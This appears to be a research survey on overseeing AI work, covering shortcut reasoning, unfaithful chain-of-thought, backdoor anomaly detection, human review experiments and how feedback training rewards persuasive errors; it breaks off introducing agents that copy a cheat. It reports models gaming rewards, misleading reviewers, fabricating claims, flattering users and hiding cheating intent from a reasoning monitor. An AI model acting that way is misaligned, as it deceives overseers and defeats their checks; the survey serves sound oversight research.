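Stronger models have the same weakness. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on competition-level inequalities. When they required sound steps as well as right answers, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested newer models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of AI judges attributed 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, to guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut.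 Counting wrong answers too, the judges found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

The panel's error rates don't support Ren and colleagues' treatment of their figures as lower bounds. On solutions that human experts had labelled, the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. At those rates, it would overstate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share is below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts. The false alarm rate must also vary, since a constant 17% would have flagged far more than 2.2% of the textbook solutions. The lower figures could therefore be too high or too low.

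What counts as a wrong reason also depends on what the reviewer wants to infer. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was supposed to test. But anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the six primes, so the shortcut doesn't matter to a user who only wanted the primes. An examiner who took the answer as evidence of skill in number theory would misjudge how the model would do on a problem it could not solve by search.

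To see how much accuracy came from shortcuts, Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid them, or to decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and that judges did not flag as shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Flagged answers therefore accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy.

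### Whether reviewers notice a bad step

Grading the reasoning works only if the reviewer can follow it, and a correct final answer makes bad steps easier to miss. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They deleted or shuffled steps, removed a necessary fact from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. They asked 195 American adults to grade solutions to simple problems. The participants recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, not much below the 80.8% of problems they could solve themselves, but did little better than chance when a step was missing.

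Nine AI models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but many were worse than people at grading. The share of spoiled solutions they recognised ranged from 25% for OpenAI's o1 to 83% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In smaller models whose internal workings could be inspected, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. This reversed a substantial share of the verdicts, which is good evidence that the answer was influencing the grade.

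One response is to train better graders. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to find faults in proofs and added a check on whether the reported faults were real. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which avoids the problem, but most work does not come in that form.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Grading the steps also assumes that the written steps led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the result would be 4. Models also sometimes write down a mistake and correct it internally, so the answer is right but the written steps do not lead to it.

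Hints can influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 reasoning models that write separate working text before the visible answer. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A reviewer who read only the answers would miss most of the influence, and one who also read the working text would still miss some of it.

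People also misread a model's written reasoning when they have it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg removed single sentences from models' solutions to simple problems to see which later sentences changed. They then showed 80 university graduates a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

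Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by restarting a model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two passages looked like similar attempts to find an error, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps poorly. Special training helped considerably when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was correct, and correct answers are the ones that pass a spot check.

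The hint experiments may make written reasoning look less reliable than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model first answered that a coin could not travel across a sea of mercury. After a hint attributed to a professor, it answered that the coin could, and its written argument changed to match. That argument may fairly describe the steps to the answer, even though it omits the hint that prompted them. Du and colleagues also cite research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. If so, written reasoning should be more informative on hard tasks than on the easy ones used in most of these experiments.

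### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault, then finding an explanation of how the model's calculations produce that prediction. This explanation is treated as the normal reason for the prediction. For a new case, a detector tests whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the footage looks unchanged but the normal reason no longer applies, so the detector can flag the case as unusual even if people don't understand what happened.

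Experiments so far have mostly used faults that researchers planted. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when others did. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct behaviour and tested them on harder questions with both correct and faulty behaviour. On average, the detectors did clearly better than chance. However, no detector worked for every task and model, and scores for the larger model on tasks other than arithmetic averaged below 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where little is at stake.

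Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report better results with a different method. They slightly alter the model's parameters many times and track how its loss, a measure of error, changes on a new output and on a set of trusted examples. If the same mechanism produced the new output and the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together. On language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, the method scored at least 0.98 on the same scale. It worked even on models trained to disguise the backdoor from other detectors. The evidence that it detects other faults is still preliminary.

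All these detectors assume that the trusted examples have the right causes. A model that behaved well in the trusted cases only to gain approval, and later misbehaved for the same purpose, might not register as unusual. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the two behaviours would still involve different mechanisms. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and that work on the idea is mostly on hold. Success with planted backdoors is encouraging but falls well short of the general guarantee the center was seeking.

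Samuel Marks, an AI researcher, has worked on a simpler version of the problem. Two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, give identical results on all the available labelled data, and the task is to tell which one gives them for the intended reason. He and several coauthors tested a method on one such classifier, which they built from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. They trained it on biographies in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so the data could not show whether it had learned to recognise profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time.

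The researchers then tried to identify the problem without using the balanced set. They divided the model's internal activity into separate features and selected the 67 that contributed most to its decisions. They read the texts that activated each feature and judged that 55 of the features were related to gender. Switching these off raised accuracy at predicting profession to 89%, and retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

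Inspection therefore revealed a difference that the available test cases could not. But the model was tiny, and people can easily recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns. Marks expected the same procedure to fail on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because researchers would have to distinguish a feature for what is true from a feature for what intelligent people believe to be true, and the examples they can understand would activate both.

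### When behaviour is enough

How a system reaches its answers matters little if its later work resembles the cases that reviewers checked. A random sample in which reviewers find no errors then supports the same upper bound on the likely error rate, whether the system recalls its answers or reasons soundly. A company that uses a model to translate weather reports has little reason to care how the model does it, as long as future reports resemble the ones already checked.

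Requiring sound reasoning also has drawbacks. One of Ren and colleagues' stricter instructions reduced the share of physics problems that models solved correctly and without shortcuts from 26.7% to 20.9%, because the models declined some problems they could have solved. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that rewards for final answers are hard to exploit when the answer checker is trustworthy. Models that grade individual steps can be biased, and another model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

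The Alignment Research Center's researcher accepts sampling as a way to learn what users ask for, such as how often they want help with homework, because nothing has adapted those requests to mislead an observer. But training has adapted the model to look good to people, so on this view a company should not assume that the model's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour the company has seen.

Both sides can agree that behaviour is better evidence when the checked cases resemble later use. This becomes harder to achieve as the capability gap grows, because reviewers can determine the correct answer mainly in easier cases, while companies want a stronger system for harder ones. In Ren and colleagues' study, a reviewer who could follow only the textbook solutions would have concluded that the models almost always reasoned properly.

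## How well people judge AI work they could not do themselves

Researchers can measure how well people judge work beyond their own ability as long as specialists still know the answers. Non-specialists supervise an AI model, and researchers check the results against the specialists' answers.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not use it reliably. The non-experts may question, prompt or retrain the model, but they may not consult the experts or their writing. Once the non-experts are satisfied with the results, the experts check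 them.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with much outdated and false material. The non-experts have to get it to give only sound advice without consulting a clinician or a textbook. They might ask the model each question in several ways and accept only answers that stay the same.

Researchers use the experts' scores to improve the supervision method over many rounds. They hope to find a method dependable enough to use without experts, as people would have to with a system that surpasses every expert. Success on today's tasks is only indirect evidence that a method would work with such a system. The design also needs tasks at which experts still beat the model, and these become scarcer as models improve.

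### An early positive result

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022 with two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, the knowledge test, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could chat with an AI assistant of 52 billion parameters but could not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts.

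| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people without it by about ten percentage points or more. On MMLU, some said they asked for definitions and single facts before asking the question itself. Others turned each option into a true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, participants said they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

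The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per test. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each test because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a superior system would not. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

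The two tests are also hard for different reasons. QuALITY participants could have answered most questions with enough time to read the story, so the model saved them time, and they could check its quotations. MMLU is closer to the situation that worries researchers, because someone who has never studied law cannot easily check a claim about it.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

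Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Such deference can raise the score without anyone detecting a mistake on an unfamiliar question.

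The message counts alone don't prove this, since people may simply talk longer about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that deference could explain the MMLU result. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and adopts the model's answer to the rest, where the model is right with probability q. Together they score

k + (1 − k)q

If the model is right with probability m on the questions the person knows, it scores km + (1 − k)q alone. The person therefore adds

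k(1 − m)

Unaided participants scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they guessed at random among the four options whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If it did equally well on the questions participants knew and those they did not, participants who used its answer whenever they did not know their own would score 43% plus 57.2% of the remaining 57%, or about 76%. Participants with access to the model scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people often half-know an answer and the model was probably better at the questions they found easy. On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, below the participants' 76.8%. That fits the reports of people checking quotations. Recchia and colleagues found no link on QuALITY between the length of a conversation and its result.

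A person who defers to the model adds less as the model improves. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to, m equals 1 and the person adds nothing. The catch rate also falls to zero, because the model's remaining mistakes are all on questions where the person accepts its answer. The person would still issue verdicts, and someone who looked only at the pair's earlier success would have no reason to worry.

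### When the reviewer knows almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues wrote two-option questions that few participants could answer, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered one question per subject after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also saw model-written arguments for both options. The participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right, and they received advice based on the strategies from the 2022 experiment.

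Participants scored 69% without the two arguments and 73% with them. The model alone scored 75%, significantly better than participants without the arguments but not those with them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper, that participants had scored 55% before talking to the model, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to the model helped them a great deal, but they would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

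Participants who saw the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although this comparison was not part of the planned analysis. Overall, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer, recorded beforehand, was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. This is real oversight, but it relied on the model being inconsistent. People would find fewer contradictions in a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

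These figures also show why people with some ability to spot errors can still lower the score. Participants corrected 38% of the model's wrong answers, which is their catch rate c. From their overall accuracy of 71%, it follows that they failed to settle on about 18% of its right answers, which is their false alarm rate f. On a question with two options, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. If the model's error rate is p, the reviewer corrects a share pc of all answers and spoils a share (1 − p)f. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

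c/f > (1 − p)/p

At an error rate of 25%, the catch rate must be more than three times the false alarm rate, and here it was only about twice as high. It would have to be more than 19 times as high at an error rate of 5%. So a reviewer must be much more discerning when the model is stronger, even if its mistakes are no harder to see.

### When research makes people surer of wrong answers

Participants in preliminary testing had little time and could not look anything up. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream".

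Participants gave the probability that each option was right, then read GPT-4's answer and gave new probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave final probabilities. They knew only that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its score was 75%. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

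Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference well within chance. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 75%. Individual scores stayed close to 75%, with a standard deviation of four to six percentage points, as expected if most people mostly followed the model. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI answers kept anyone from scoring higher, but the result makes that possibility worth testing.

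GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. On these, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and their research raised their confidence further on average. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. But it raised confidence in wrong answers even in a second wave of the experiment, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

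Participants' written explanations suggest why. Many looked for support for the answer and took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who could not settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another used the research questions to check whether the findings matched the AI's answer, and found that they did.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related bias, automation bias, is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept an answer without checking it, whereas a reviewer with confirmation bias does check, but in a way that is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

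People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search turns up nothing against it. But if they weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should on average fall over many questions, because they should find evidence against a wrong answer more often than evidence for it. The result therefore suggests a bias, though there were only 12 questions, and online material on some of them may have been misleading.

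The research questions may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought that only 39% of those written for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants who followed the unhelpful questions had less time for useful searches. In the first wave, participants who received the research questions did worse than those who did not, 72% against 74%, but the difference disappeared in the second wave.

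Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that stronger methods or easier checking might avoid the bias. Both methods of helping the reviewer were simple, every question had only two options, and the reviewers were not experts. The models in both experiments are also several generations old. The experiments do establish that giving people a model's answer, time, internet access and a financial incentive is not enough to make them better judges than the model.

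### Physicians and a failing AI

Most participants in these experiments had no training in the subjects. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested medically trained people in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They describe the group as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced.

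The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They had actually set its recommendations by hand, making it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, they also showed a visual display from a different recording than the one playing, as an extra sign of a serious malfunction.

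Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block the participants did worse than the AI, which means they rejected roughly 10% to 20% of its correct recommendations. From the second block on they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its mistakes, but they did worse than they would have without it.

That comparison comes from half the participants, who had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to keep people from anchoring on the AI's answer. The participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but their revised answers got worse as the AI did. In the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, a difference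 of little more than one recording in ten is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but the results show no sign of the expected benefit.

Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants, faced with repeated disagreement, doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a reported accuracy of 96%. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

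Everyone in the trial went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block is hard to interpret because the mismatched display may have confused people as well as warned them. The decline was also far steeper than in most real malfunctions, and a gradual one would probably be harder to notice. Participants could not consult other records or examine a patient, and access to the patient might have made some errors easier to catch.

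The physicians could do the task themselves, so the trial does not involve a capability gap in the usual sense. This makes the result more worrying for oversight of stronger systems, because the physicians gave up a sound independent judgement that a reviewer of superhuman work would not have in the first place.

### When people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 other experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 separate comparisons. The researchers expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

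| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Most important for oversight, the pair did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro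 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did matter. Pairing people with AI reduced performance when they had to choose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when passing or rejecting an output. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive, though not clearly different from zero.

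These averages combine very different tasks, mostly done in laboratories, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023. There are also reasons to keep a reviewer other than average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues mention cases in which law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or in which the AI does not share human values. A reviewer who spoils a few good answers may be worth having if the errors they catch would be disastrous.

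A recent reply to the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. It found that only 10 of the meta-analysis's 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. Without such feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. When participants had both feedback and explanations, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, with an effect of +0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse, with an effect of −0.31. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results, and Berger and colleagues call for direct tests.

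If they are right, organisations should train reviewers on cases with known answers. However, feedback requires a ground truth, which is missing for work that reviewers cannot judge. Reviewers could practise on easier cases, but they might then learn to trust the system because it makes few mistakes on those.

### Whether reviewers find the actual error

Most of these experiments count a rejection as correct whenever the answer was wrong, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed proof because of a sound step is still scored as correct. Such a reviewer may have been lucky, or may rely on a superficial cue such as awkward wording, and will probably do worse when the work is harder or better presented.

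Testing how well people judge work they could not do themselves requires material in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct, and flawed ones with notes on where or how the reasoning fails. Models wrote some of the flawed solutions and experts wrote others. For questions on law, surgery and Lojban, experts assessed the solutions sentence by sentence, annotating more than 4,000 sentences in total.

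The reviewer, here an AI model, has to decide whether a solution is sound and, if it is not, identify the error. Another model then compares the reviewer's explanation with the expert's. In one set of programming examples, each argument reaches the right verdict on a program but misdescribes what is wrong with it, so a test that scored only verdicts would mark it correct. Here the reviewer has to explain the mistake in the argument.

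An earlier version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts still beat the best models on some of the tasks. The models also differed widely in how well they found errors, so researchers can have a weaker model stand in for the human reviewer and a stronger one for the system under review. This is much cheaper than recruiting people. Such experiments will not reproduce every human weakness, and flaws written for a dataset may differ from those a strong system makes unprompted.

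### What a fair test compares

A method of oversight should at least do better than simply agreeing with the AI. Many experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, have used an easier comparison called consultancy. A single AI adviser argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees scores only 50%, so almost any help looks valuable. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for its own answer, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, with human judges and a leading model as adviser, in which any method had beaten open consultancy. A stricter version of open consultancy would also train the adviser to be convincing.

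Researchers should report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, because a reviewer who accepts every answer can still have high overall accuracy. The separate results also give the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, which researchers can use to calculate whether the same reviewer would improve or worsen the results of a model with a different error rate.

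In one experiment, more capable AI judges did better at assessing debates. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so Recchia and colleagues suggest that those judges may simply have known more of the answers. To test for this, studies should make the questions harder as they go. If reviewers do well only because they know some of the answers, their advantage will shrink as the questions move beyond their knowledge.

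Researchers also need to repeat the test with stronger models, since people who succeed by finding contradictions may fail against a model that makes fewer of them. Some reviewers should see the model's answer before they begin, because in practice reviewers will usually know or be able to guess it. Researchers should also vary how long reviewers have, to see whether extra time corrects a mistaken first impression or, as in the experiment with online research, strengthens it.

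## What a model learns from reviewers' verdicts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use reviewers' verdicts to train a model as well as to measure it, so reviewers' mistakes influence the model's later answers.

Suppose that reviewers approve 80% of a model's correct answers and 85% of its persuasive wrong ones, perhaps because some correct answers are blunt or hard to follow. Training that makes highly rated answers more likely will then favour the wrong ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, the wrong answers would get the higher approval rate about 80% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this would happen 99.8% of the time, so collecting more ratings makes training more likely to favour the wrong answers.

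On these answers the reviewers' catch rate, 15%, is lower than their false alarm rate, 20%, so the verdicts point the wrong way.

### How training lowers the catch rate

Reviewers can be this bad at spotting persuasive errors and still catch a good share of all errors, as long as most errors are clumsy. Suppose 70% of an untrained model's answers are correct, 25% are clumsy errors that reviewers approve only 10% of the time, and 5% are persuasive errors. The reviewers then catch 78% of all errors.

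Developers usually train for high scores while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia give the ideal solution to this trade-off in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(βr)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. The table applies this formula to the example, with the approval rate as the score.

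| Training strength β | Correct | Clumsy errors | Persuasive errors | Answers approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | almost none | 11% | 81% | 15% |
| 50 | 53% | none | 47% | 82% | 15% |
| 100 | 9% | none | 91% | 85% | 15% |

Moderate training helps a great deal because it removes the clumsy errors. More training replaces correct answers with persuasive errors, yet approval keeps rising, so a company that watches only approval cannot tell when to stop. Its original measurement of the catch rate, 78%, is also out of date. If the company used it to correct for reviewer mistakes, it would estimate an error rate slightly below zero for the second row and further below zero for the other two. An analyst might round these estimates up to zero and report that the model makes no errors, although an impossible estimate is at least a sign that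 the catch rate has changed.

Real training is less exact than this formula and may stop long before the last row, but the direction of change holds generally. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. Under weak training, comparing the average scores of answers with and without the behaviour is enough to predict the direction. Under strong training, a few bad answers with very high scores can make the behaviour more common even if its average score is low. If the original model almost never produces the behaviour, training has little to amplify.

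They applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, which became widely known through a GPT-4o release that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreeing answers became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

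Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, so it works only for a fault that developers already know how to recognise.

### When a fault pays

Suppose a fault earns a model a gain g, for instance by making an unfinished task look finished, and the model keeps this gain even if a reviewer finds the fault. Reviewers check a share q of outputs, catch a share c of the faults they check, and impose a penalty L for each one. The average penalty is qcL, so the fault pays when

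g > qcL

If reviewers check every output but catch only 2% of faults, the penalty must exceed 50g. If they check a tenth of the outputs with the same detection rate, it must exceed 500g. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average, so the model does not have to calculate these thresholds.

A very large penalty might seem to solve the problem, but reviewers also penalise sound outputs by mistake. With a false alarm rate f, a sound output loses qfL on average, and the fault pays when

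g > q(c − f)L

If reviewers check every output, catch 30% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound work, a penalty above 4g is enough to deter faults. If they catch only 6% of faults, the penalty has to exceed 100g. If they catch 2%, no penalty is large enough, and raising it makes faults more attractive, because reviewers are more likely to penalize sound work than faulty work.

Penalties can also lower the catch rate, because the faults that escape them are the ones reviewers find hardest to see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) with a monitor that could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

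### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) is the best-known test of this problem with human reviewers. The researchers trained small models of that period either to answer a two-option question about a long story and argue for the answer, or to write a program. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest of a problem's tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Reviewers then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

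| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the three to five tests reviewers wrote but failed the full set. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few examples could also be misled and miss the problem.

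Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code. They found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have found the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the stories. Both the model and the reward models could therefore favour correct answers only by judging how plausible an argument sounded.

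Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings. They gave the full story to both models, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy hardly improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect.

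The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when the source of reward cannot distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. A capability gap would create a third situation, which neither team tested, in which the model has all the relevant information and the judge does not.

Other studies have found that misleading language can increase along with approval. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On a test about marketplaces, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. In one set of tests with a stubborn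 listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Because the reward did not depend on truth, this result shows how quickly small models can learn to fabricate when fabrication is rewarded, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary feedback rewards it.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Verdicts can also spread a fault among AI agents without any training. In November 2026, Vaid reported 17 experiments on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass that test and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

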